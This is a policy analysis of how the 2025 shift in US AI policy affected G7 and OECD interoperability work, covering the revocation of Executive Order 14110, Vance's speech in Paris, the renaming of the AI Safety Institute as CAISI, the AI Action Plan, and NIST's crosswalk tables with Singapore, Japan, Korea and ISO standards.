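# The 2025 shift in US AI policy and its effect on G7 and OECD interoperability

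## What the G7, the OECD and the United States had built by January 2025

Governments guide and regulate artificial intelligence through a growing number of separate frameworks, including laws, voluntary guidelines, technical standards and testing schemes. Interoperability is the ability of national frameworks to work together, so that following one helps a company show compliance with another even though the rules differ. The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have promoted interoperability since 2023. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. The OECD is a policy forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

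The United States supplied much of the material for the joint work. Other governments compared their own guidance with an American risk-management framework, and an American institute convened the first network of government AI testers. In 2025 the second Trump administration changed US policy on AI, which made it unclear how much of the joint work would last. That depends partly on how much there was to lose, and by January 2025 the work had produced many documents but relatively few obligations.

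### Interoperability and its rivals

Harmonisation means identical rules on both sides of a border, which is more demanding than interoperability. Under mutual recognition, the rules differ but an authority in one country accepts an assessment from the other. The EU and the United States already do this for some goods. Their joint ministerial forum, the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), met in Sweden in May 2023, and the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024) lists two results of that kind. They extended a mutual recognition agreement on medicines manufacturing to veterinary products and updated another on marine equipment. They had no such agreement for AI, so a European regulator was free to ignore a company's assessment of its model under an American framework.

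*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, summarises an April 2026 dialogue of the Forum for Cooperation on AI. One participant argued that "interoperability" should refer only to the technical and semantic layers, where systems exchange and use information. For organisations and laws, the participant preferred "compatibility", meaning that distinct rules coexist and policy differences remain. If officials discuss legal differences as if they were technical mismatches, a contested policy choice can look like a technical necessity.

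The objection seems right about law. A legislature has to decide whether a voluntary risk assessment should count towards a legal duty, and a table of matching items cannot settle that. But official texts also apply "interoperability" to legal and policy frameworks, and that usage is now established.

The same participants saw a use for modest tools. Some warned that harmonisation can drift towards a lowest common denominator, and mutual recognition would first need common taxonomies, benchmarks and assessment procedures. A map from a national framework to a few well-known ones could come sooner. According to Tanner and colleagues, such a map would show firms that "complying with one largely satisfies the others". This fairly describes what the whole effort promised, though the benefit to firms depends heavily on how much "largely" covers.

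### Three texts that set the goal

The oldest of the three is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. It has five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment without legal force. Ministers revised this one in May 2024, partly because national AI policies had multiplied. Under the new wording, governments should work within and across jurisdictions to "promote interoperable governance and policy environments, as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide how far to go. Another clause favours "global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI".

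The G7's digital ministers had taken up the theme a year earlier, under Japan's presidency. In their declaration of 30 April 2023, they stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" while recognising that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members" (G7, 2023). They also praised the OECD's work mapping what such frameworks had in common. They annexed an action plan for "global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI", and counted regulation itself among these tools, along with technical standards and assurance techniques.

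The G7 plan has five short points. Members would support interoperable tools in general, encourage wider participation in standards bodies, and hold a workshop on risk frameworks, auditing and possible certification. They would also work with the OECD and UNESCO on metrics and encourage developing economies to adopt the OECD AI Principles. The plan's commitments use verbs such as "support", "endeavor" and "seek", and no member agreed to accept any assessment made by another.

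On 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a code for companies, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, or HAIP Code of Conduct. The European Commission traces the code to the TTC meeting of May 2023, after which the G7 pursued the idea through the Hiroshima AI Process, its initiative on advanced AI.

The Code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems:

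- Developers should identify and reduce risks before and during release (action 1), and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards (action 2). The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves.
- They should report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do (3), share information about incidents (4) and disclose their risk-management policies (5).
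- They should protect model weights and other assets against theft and insiders (6), and help users identify AI-generated content, for instance by watermarking (7).
- Research on risks (8) and on global problems such as climate and health (9) should have priority.
- They should help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them (10), and protect personal data and intellectual property (11).

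The G7's common list of actions for companies is "voluntary guidance", and the G7 added that "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". Each government could therefore turn the list into law, issue it as guidance, or do nothing with it. The members also promised monitoring tools, which the OECD piloted in 2024 as the HAIP Reporting Framework.

### The American framework that others mapped to

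Principles and codes this general are hard to compare item by item. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published a more usable reference, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF). It has four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, roles and risk culture. *Map* establishes a system's context: who will use it, for what, and whom it might harm. *Measure* covers testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* covers ranking them and putting resources into reducing them. The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 numbered subcategories.

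Several features made the framework a convenient common reference for comparing AI guidance. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) describes the draft as "law- and regulation-agnostic", so a foreign government could map its guidance to it without taking a view on American law. The numbering let both sides refer to specific parts of the framework. NIST also published its first comparison tables, called crosswalks, in the month it released the framework, and kept a public list of crosswalks that others could add to. Submitters had to map to a free resource, represent the AI RMF accurately and leave out advertising.

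A hub also requires fewer tables. Comparing seven frameworks pair by pair takes 21 tables, while comparing six of them with the seventh takes six. But a Singaporean item and a Korean item that both match the same American category may match different parts of it, so they may not match each other.

### One row of a crosswalk

In October 2023 NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. AI Verify combines software tests of the AI system with process checks, for which a company documents what it has done. The crosswalk table's first row covers the category GOVERN 1 (NIST, 2023). To meet it, an organisation must have policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks that are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively".

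The two agencies placed 17 AI Verify items beside that sentence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* (2024) gives the items' wording, summarized below.

| AI Verify items matched to GOVERN 1 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.1 | Aligns with Singapore's data protection guidance |
| Reproducibility 3.2.1, 3.11.1, 3.14.1 | Checks data quality, records input and output distributions so that drift shows up in retraining, and monitors the live model |
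| Safety 4.1.1, 4.3.1 | Submits an assessment of the system's risks and assigns a reviewer who knows how people will use it |
| Security 5.4.1, 5.5, 5.7 | Secures the system in development, in deployment and at the end of its life |
| Robustness 6.1.1, 6.5 | Keeps data current and representative, and plans for attacks on the live system |
| Fairness 7.2, 7.7, 7.8 | Tests for bias throughout the lifecycle and lets people flag it |
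| Data Governance 8.3.1 | Confirms an assessment against relevant regulations or industry standards |
| Human Agency and Oversight 10.1.2 | Organises information for the people who review and monitor the system |
| Organisational Considerations 12.1 | Nothing yet: the item was still "in development" |

Suppose a bank in Singapore has completed the 16 items that have any text. It can conclude that it already holds a good part of the evidence an American client might want under GOVERN 1, and it saves real work because it knows which files to pull.

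The bank cannot conclude that it meets GOVERN 1, because AI Verify deals with a particular AI system and the practices around it, while GOVERN 1 deals with the whole organisation. The bank could complete every check for one credit-scoring model and have no policy for its other models. One of GOVERN 1's seven subcategories also covers an inventory of the organisation's AI systems, which none of the 16 items involves. Meeting GOVERN 1 does not show that a firm meets the AI Verify items either. Item 1.1.1 requires consulting Singapore's data protection guidance, which an American firm with excellent internal policies would have had no reason to do.

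The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* identifies further limits to the mapping. The agencies left out AI Verify's software tests because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to match them with. AI Verify sets no pass mark. At the time, it supported conventional supervised-learning models, not the generative systems that the HAIP Code of Conduct addresses. NIST also cautions that a listing in any such table does not imply that either framework "comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

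### The crosswalks made before 2025

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, the agency's public list, includes the following tables with dates before 2025, and one without a date.

| Date | Matched to the NIST AI RMF | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | OECD AI Principles, proposed EU AI Act and two US policy documents | NIST |
| 26 January 2023 | Final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management | NIST |
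| 12 April 2023 | A software trade association's framework for trust in AI | BSA |
| October 2023 | Singapore's AI Verify | NIST, with Singapore |
| 11 April 2024 | ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | INCITS, a US standards committee |
| 29 April 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, part 1: terminology | Japan's AI Safety Institute, with NIST |
| 17 September 2024 | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, part 2: concepts | Japan's AI Safety Institute, with NIST |
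| 23 December 2024 | Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | TTA, a Korean telecoms standards body |
| No date | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | Microsoft |

Of the three Asian partners, only Japan belongs to the G7. Japan and Korea are OECD members, and Singapore belongs to neither group. The G7 and the OECD stated the goal, but much of the detailed matching took place bilaterally, between Washington and interested governments. No European government provided a crosswalk. The one table that dealt with European law dates from before the EU adopted the AI Act and related only NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI to the proposal, so a company could not have used it to check its legal duties.

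Some of the tables are also much more informative than others. In NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, the second part of the Japanese crosswalk, the two institutes compared 39 topics and entered "No differences noted" for 33, which, according to a footnote, does not mean there are none. Privacy and explainability are among the 33, although NIST's *Crosswalk 1* records that the Japanese guidelines define neither term. The Japanese text does define "human-centric", which the American text leaves undefined.

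TTA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2024), the Korean document, shows gaps more openly. It matches 67 Korean checks to the 72 American subcategories, then does the same in the other direction, and marks the items that have no match. Three of the seven subcategories under GOVERN 1 have "No equivalent item" in Korea: setting the level of risk management by risk tolerance, keeping an inventory of AI systems, and retiring systems safely. Four Korean checks have no American equivalent, including one for bias in the user interface. For a compliance officer, a table that shows where the extra work lies is probably more useful than one that reports broad agreement.

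### The Trade and Technology Council up to April 2024

The United States and the EU worked together on AI mostly through the TTC, which they had founded in June 2021. At its third ministerial meeting, in December 2022, they adopted a joint AI roadmap that covered shared terminology, cooperation on technical standards and tools, and the monitoring of AI risks. Each of these three areas would have an expert group. Longer-term plans included a public hub of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness, and a tracker of existing and emerging risks.

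The EU and the United States meant to keep separate rules. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) acknowledged "different views on regulatory approaches", including who should be responsible for assessing risk and how much to leave to voluntary measures. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, read the roadmap as an attempt to make policies interoperable through shared terms, not to harmonise regulation. Officials were blunter at a public event in 2023, where they spoke of "retaining full autonomy" and said that the "TTC will not produce standards" (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

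The most concrete product was a shared EU-U.S. vocabulary for AI. The first edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in May 2023 with 65 terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*. It left out any term that legislators in Brussels or Washington were still defining, so as not to interfere. This excluded the terms for which a legal mismatch would cost companies most. The Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* added 13 terms and amended 24 in April 2024.

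That edition came out with the TTC's sixth and last ministerial, held in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. In the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the two sides called the roadmap essential "to minimize divergence as appropriate" and encouraged developers to apply the HAIP Code of Conduct. They also announced a dialogue between the European AI Office, the Commission's new body for AI, and the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up after President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Scientists from the two would exchange information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends.

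In the joint statement, the two institutions only "committed to establishing" this dialogue, but the European Commission lists it as already established. Neither document reports a finished hub of metrics or a risk tracker, 16 months after the roadmap. Both projects were already behind before the US administration changed.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Model testing moved faster and involved more countries. Even the critic at the 2026 dialogue would call this work "interoperability", since testers in two countries can compare results only if they measure the same thing in the same way. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network of the public bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and were possible members. But according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024),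 Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September that Kenya would take the final place.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These members include five of the seven G7 countries, plus the Commission. The network also brought Singapore, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, together with the American and European testers.

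The United States had a large role in this work. The Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting. In a November 2024 fact sheet on the launch, NIST announced more than $11 million in funding and the Network's first joint test of a model. NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, wrote the AI RMF and kept the list of crosswalks, so a new policy at that one agency could affect both the mapping and the testing.

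## Four changes in US policy, January to July 2025

Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025. In the next six months his administration revoked the main US executive order on AI, attacked foreign regulation in a speech at a summit in Paris, gave the US AI Safety Institute a new name and mandate, and published a national plan for AI. The revocation ended legal duties. The plan mostly set goals, though it also assigned work to federal agencies.

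### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 leaders welcomed the HAIP Code of Conduct. The text in the Federal Register (2023) includes a section on American leadership abroad, which gave several departments work that bore directly on interoperability:

- The Secretary of State had to lead efforts towards "a strong international framework" for AI. This meant encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those of American companies, and developing common regulatory principles for foreign nations.
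- The Secretary of Commerce had 270 days to plan how the United States would promote AI standards with allies and standards bodies. The plan could cover terminology, data practices, assurance and risk management, and had to follow the principles of the NIST AI RMF.
- The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had a year to publish a playbook that applied the AI RMF to conditions in other countries.
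- The Secretary of Homeland Security had to encourage other countries to adopt American AI guidelines for critical infrastructure.

NIST had started its crosswalks before the order, but the order directed much of the government to promote the framework. It also created a way to make parts of the framework mandatory in the US. Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF into its guidelines for critical infrastructure operators, and other agencies were then to take steps to mandate those guidelines.

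The order's most binding requirement applied to AI developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have Commerce require reports from companies developing the most capable models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set other thresholds, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

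These reports went to the US government, and the order's reporting section did not provide for sharing them with other countries, so foreign regulators lost little directly when the reporting requirement ended. But the United States no longer had a binding federal rule for frontier models that other governments could compare with their own.

Trump revoked the AI order on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Executive Order 14148, 2025) lists it in one line among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The stated purpose of the rescissions mentions diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but not AI.

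Three days later, Trump gave a reason in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), describing existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and asked for an action plan within 180 days. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

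Executive Order 14179 did not replace the international section. It gives no instructions on allies, the G7, the OECD or technical standards, and it does not prohibit working with them. Officials who had been promoting the AI RMF abroad lost their presidential mandate but were not ordered to stop.

The AI RMF survived because it did not depend on Biden's order. NIST had published it nine months before the order, in which Biden asked only for a companion document on generative AI. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and a president cannot revoke a statute by executive order. An administration opposed to regulation also had less reason to remove a framework that companies use voluntarily. The companion document fell within the review because it was produced under the revoked order.

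Trump later returned to the idea of early government access to new models, but made it voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, which asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before releasing them to other trusted partners.

### Vance's speech in Paris

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, after earlier summits in Britain and South Korea. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He also argued against foreign regulation, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

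Vance argued that restricting AI at this early stage would paralyse a promising technology and "unfairly benefit incumbents". He attributed US leadership in AI to an "open regulatory environment" that let companies experiment and invest. He expected the United States to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion in global AI spending in 2028. He said other countries could follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", but objected that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, saying "America cannot and will not accept that".

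He cited two European laws as evidence. He said the Digital Services Act forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms, and that some had blocked European users.

Later in the speech, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company. He also warned against cheap technology subsidised by authoritarian regimes. Buying it, he said, meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (quoted in DW). He acknowledged that safety concerns would remain but wanted leaders to focus on the opportunity.

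Vance's argument was narrower than his tone suggested. Both of his European examples are laws about online content and personal data, and he named neither the EU's AI Act nor the G7 or OECD. He also called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI, so he did not reject international rules altogether. His point about compliance costs could equally have supported interoperability, but he asked foreign governments for lighter rules and did not discuss making existing ones easier to combine.

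The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it. The Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that China was among the signatories and that the text called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy".

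The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government gave its reasons in a letter from the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the UK agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She also promised that future British AI legislation would "promote interoperability".

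Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with in the statement. Britain apparently wanted more substance on governance, whereas the United States wanted less than the statement already contained. CSIS notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague.

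The speech and the refusal did not change any legal commitments. The United States remained an adherent to the OECD AI Principles and one of the governments behind the HAIP Code of Conduct. The summit's move away from safety predated Vance's speech, and CSIS attributes it largely to the host, President Emmanuel Macron, who wanted to promote adoption and investment. Macron also favoured cutting red tape, though DW reports that he considered regulation necessary for trust.

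### From safety institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which did much of the joint technical work, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out six tasks for CAISI.

| CAISI's task | Compared with earlier work |
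|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Continues |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Continues |
| Assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, foreign adoption and international competition | Evaluation continues, with more emphasis on rivals |
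| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Evaluation continues, with more emphasis on rivals |
| Coordinate testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Continues |
| Represent US interests abroad against unnecessary regulation, and seek US dominance of international standards | New |

Most of CAISI's practical work continued. It remained inside NIST, and its dealings with developers remained voluntary. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements covered only some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the test results.

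Lutnick said that regulation and censorship had been used "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This describes the institute poorly, since it worked through voluntary agreements. The reporting requirements came from Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked, so the June announcement did not remove any legal duty from developers.

The new task matters more for relations with other governments. CAISI has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This wording leaves room to accept some foreign rules, but the United States decides which ones are necessary. The task could also conflict with CAISI's testing. If its scientists found that an American model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, publishing the result could strengthen the case for a European rule that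 CAISI has to oppose. Foreign testers might reasonably ask whether this conflict affects what CAISI shares, even if its measurements are sound.

The US aim for technical standards also changed. Biden's order required Commerce to prepare "a coordinated effort with key international allies and partners", while CAISI's job is to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". An American expert might propose the same technical test under either instruction, but partners have more reason to suspect a standard when its sponsor has said it wants to dominate the process. Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI includes neither work with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes nor a decision to leave it.

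### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI action plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes the plan's policy goals as nonbinding. The plan could direct federal agencies, but it did not by itself amend a law, withdraw the United States from an organisation or create duties for companies.

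The part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) most relevant to interoperability is a short passage on Chinese influence in international bodies. It names the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The administration supports "like-minded nations working together" on AI, but argues that "too many" of these bodies' efforts involve burdensome regulation, vague "codes of conduct" that promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, or Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

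The passage does not specify which complaint applies to which organisation. "Codes of conduct" suggests the HAIP Code, the G7's best-known AI text, though the plan never names it. Parts of that code are vague, but most of its 11 actions concern testing, security and disclosure. The closest it comes to a cultural agenda is perhaps the priority it gives to research on climate and other global problems. The complaint about Chinese companies fits the G7 and the OECD poorly, because China belongs to neither.

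The instruction that follows this criticism is milder. It directs the State and Commerce departments to "leverage the U.S. position in international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence, which they can do only if the United States keeps its seats in those bodies. The plan therefore suggested that the United States would bargain hard over future G7 and OECD texts, and the later declarations are better evidence of the policy than the plan's criticism.

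The administration also wants to export the full American AI "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI ...". Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 to set up a programme for this. Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department, which consults the State Department and the White House science office. The chosen proposals receive priority status and access to federal support, including loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance, according to the law firm Akin Gump in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

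Unlike a crosswalk, an export package could bring American standards into a country along with the chips and models, before its government has compared those standards with any others. This may well be convenient for a country with no framework of its own. Adopting standards this way is closer to harmonisation on American terms than to interoperability, although the plan does not specify which standards the packages should include.

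Although the administration objected to international regulation, it asked allies to match US export controls. The plan recommends penalties, such as secondary tariffs, for allies that supply US adversaries with the goods that the United States withholds.

The plan also directs NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This confirmed that the administration intended to keep the framework, but governments whose crosswalks referred to the 2023 edition could no longer assume its text would stay the same.

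### How strong is the administration's case?

The argument that regulation is costly had support outside the government. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the Paris speech as a rejection of risk-averse European regulation. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". Compliance costs are usually harder for small firms to bear than for large ones. But the G7 and OECD texts are voluntary and impose few such costs, so the argument is stronger against EU law than against the bodies that the plan criticised.

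Chinese influence is a serious concern in organisations where China has a seat. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the American and Chinese action plans, describes how China uses UN-led bodies to promote state control of AI. According to the same paper, the United States promotes its own idea of "trusted" governance through the OECD principles and the G7. If so, weakening the OECD and the G7 would deprive Washington of some of its best forums for opposing China.

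The third argument rests on America's technical lead. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the White House writes. Vance's complaint about the GDPR is evidence against this. American firms follow the EU's privacy rules because the EU controls access to a large market, even though it doesn't have the largest technology companies. A lead in chips and models gives the United States influence over technical standards, but probably much less over other countries' laws.

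In a separate analysis, the Atlantic Council also criticises the export programme. It considers governance the weakest layer of the US offer and warns that broad US export controls limit sales of complete AI packages. A government that buys a package can still pass its own AI law, and the American suppliers would then have to show that they comply with it.

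## Crosswalks, the Trade and Technology Council and model evaluation after the shift

NIST added three tables to its public list of crosswalks in the first seven months of Trump's second term. The first is dated 28 May 2025, six days before Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The other two are dated 14 August, three weeks after the AI Action Plan criticised the G7 and the OECD.

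| Date | American text | Matched to | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Generative AI Profile, the AI RMF's companion document | Singapore's AI Verify | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| 14 August 2025 | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management (revised table) | INCITS |
| 14 August 2025 | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems | INCITS |

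### What the new crosswalks cover

NIST provided none of these tables itself, although it had provided the first Singaporean one in October 2023. This change of provider began under Biden, when outside bodies supplied the 2024 crosswalks, in Japan's case with NIST's help.

NIST states in a disclaimer on the list that including a crosswalk does not imply endorsement of the resource mapped to the AI RMF. Its staff check each submission against the listing rules, including the one on accuracy. A listing therefore gives a company some assurance that the crosswalk represents the AI RMF correctly, but the company cannot tell a client or a regulator that NIST considers AI Verify, or an ISO standard, a substitute for the AI RMF.

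The Singaporean table listed by NIST (2025) covers both traditional and generative AI, which fills a gap left by the 2023 crosswalk, when AI Verify did not yet support generative systems. The new table matches 212 suggested actions from the Generative AI Profile to AI Verify items. Every action has at least one match, but some of the matches may be loose. A single accountability item, 9.10.1, is matched to 19 different American actions, and a firm that has addressed that item has probably not carried out all 19 in full. The 2024 Korean table was more useful in this respect because it included "No equivalent item" entries.

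The revised table for ISO/IEC 23894 is much coarser. It matches clauses of the standard only to the four functions of the AI RMF, so a company cannot use it to find which of the 72 subcategories it has missed. NIST lists one clause without a match, on communication and consultation during risk management, although it matches the clause on *establishing* communication and consultation to the *govern* function.

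By late June 2026 NIST's list contained nothing newer than these tables. No G7 government had added a crosswalk since the Japanese one of September 2024, and the only entry on European law was still the January 2023 table, which refers to the proposed AI Act. European governments had supplied no crosswalks before 2025 either, so the American shift did not create this gap, but the gap matters more now that the act's transparency rules apply. They took effect on 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A company cannot use NIST's list to find out how far its AI RMF paperwork covers the transparency rules.

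The pause after August 2025 is also unusually long. It had lasted ten months by late June 2026, while the longest earlier gap between dated entries was about six months. The list is short and additions are irregular, so this is weak evidence, but partners have a plausible reason to wait because NIST is rewriting the text they would have to map to.

### What a revised AI RMF would do to existing tables

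In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan called for changes to the AI RMF, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress". At the end of September, NIST's general AI page still listed the framework under its old name.

The damage the revision does to crosswalks depends on how broadly NIST interprets the requirement to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The narrowest interpretation would change a few phrases, such as the mention of workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in the category GOVERN 3, and leave most rows of most crosswalks intact. Under a broader interpretation, NIST might also remove items on bias and fairness, which are important in many foreign frameworks.

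One row of the new Singaporean crosswalk matches action MS-2.11-002 in NIST's Generative AI Profile to Fairness 7.2.1, one of AI Verify's checks for bias. Under this action, an organisation assesses fairness, including how well a generative system performs for different demographic groups. If NIST deleted the action, the row would refer to something no longer in the Profile.

A Singaporean bank with a customer-service chatbot still has to test for bias if it wants to complete AI Verify, but it no longer has an American item under which to file the results for a client in New York. The client may still want the results, and the bank would have to explain their relevance without the crosswalk table.

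An American company entering Singapore has a worse problem. It works through the revised American list, finds no such test and so isn't directed to Fairness 7.2.1. It may still reach that item through action MS-3.3-003, on biases and stereotypes in generated content, which maps to it too. Ten of the 212 actions map to a fairness item in AI Verify. The two sides could quickly repair the table if NIST deleted one of them, but deleting all ten would leave AI Verify's fairness items with no American counterpart.

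The old table would still be an accurate comparison with the earlier edition, which a company could keep using voluntarily. Renumbering could cause errors that are harder to notice. If NIST closed the gaps left by deleted items, an old code could point to a different requirement. NIST could avoid this by leaving deleted numbers empty.

The crosswalk with Singapore refers to the AI RMF's companion, but the Action Plan ordered a revision of the AI RMF itself. NIST could revise the main framework first and leave the companion tied to subcategories that no longer exist.

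American terminology has meanwhile changed faster than the framework. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. NIST has begun to comply. In November it announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is intended to establish "a common language" for the field and refers throughout to "SI systems" (NIST, 2026).

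Outside the US government, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A European official could therefore mistake an American document about ordinary software for one about machines that do not yet exist. A note at the top of a crosswalk would prevent most of this confusion. However, Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST devoted a table to terminology in 2024, and the EU and the United States wrote two editions of a joint vocabulary. Giella found in December that some federal agencies were still using "AI".

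### Common standards as an alternative

A crosswalk is less necessary where companies in different countries follow the same technical standard. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, NIST set up a project page for "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it gives to private standards bodies as proposals. Those bodies then develop the drafts by consensus and may change them considerably. NIST says one reason for working faster is the need to "prevent fragmentation of governance frameworks".

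The first full draft, from July 2026, contains guidance and templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets. A second will offer a general approach to testing and evaluation. If an international body adopted the documentation template, a developer could in principle publish one document for readers in Tokyo, Brussels and Washington.

NIST also published a draft framework for organisations that want to build their own AI evaluations, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) by ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards. Customised tests may suit each organisation better, but their results will be harder to compare across borders unless organisations report them in a common form.

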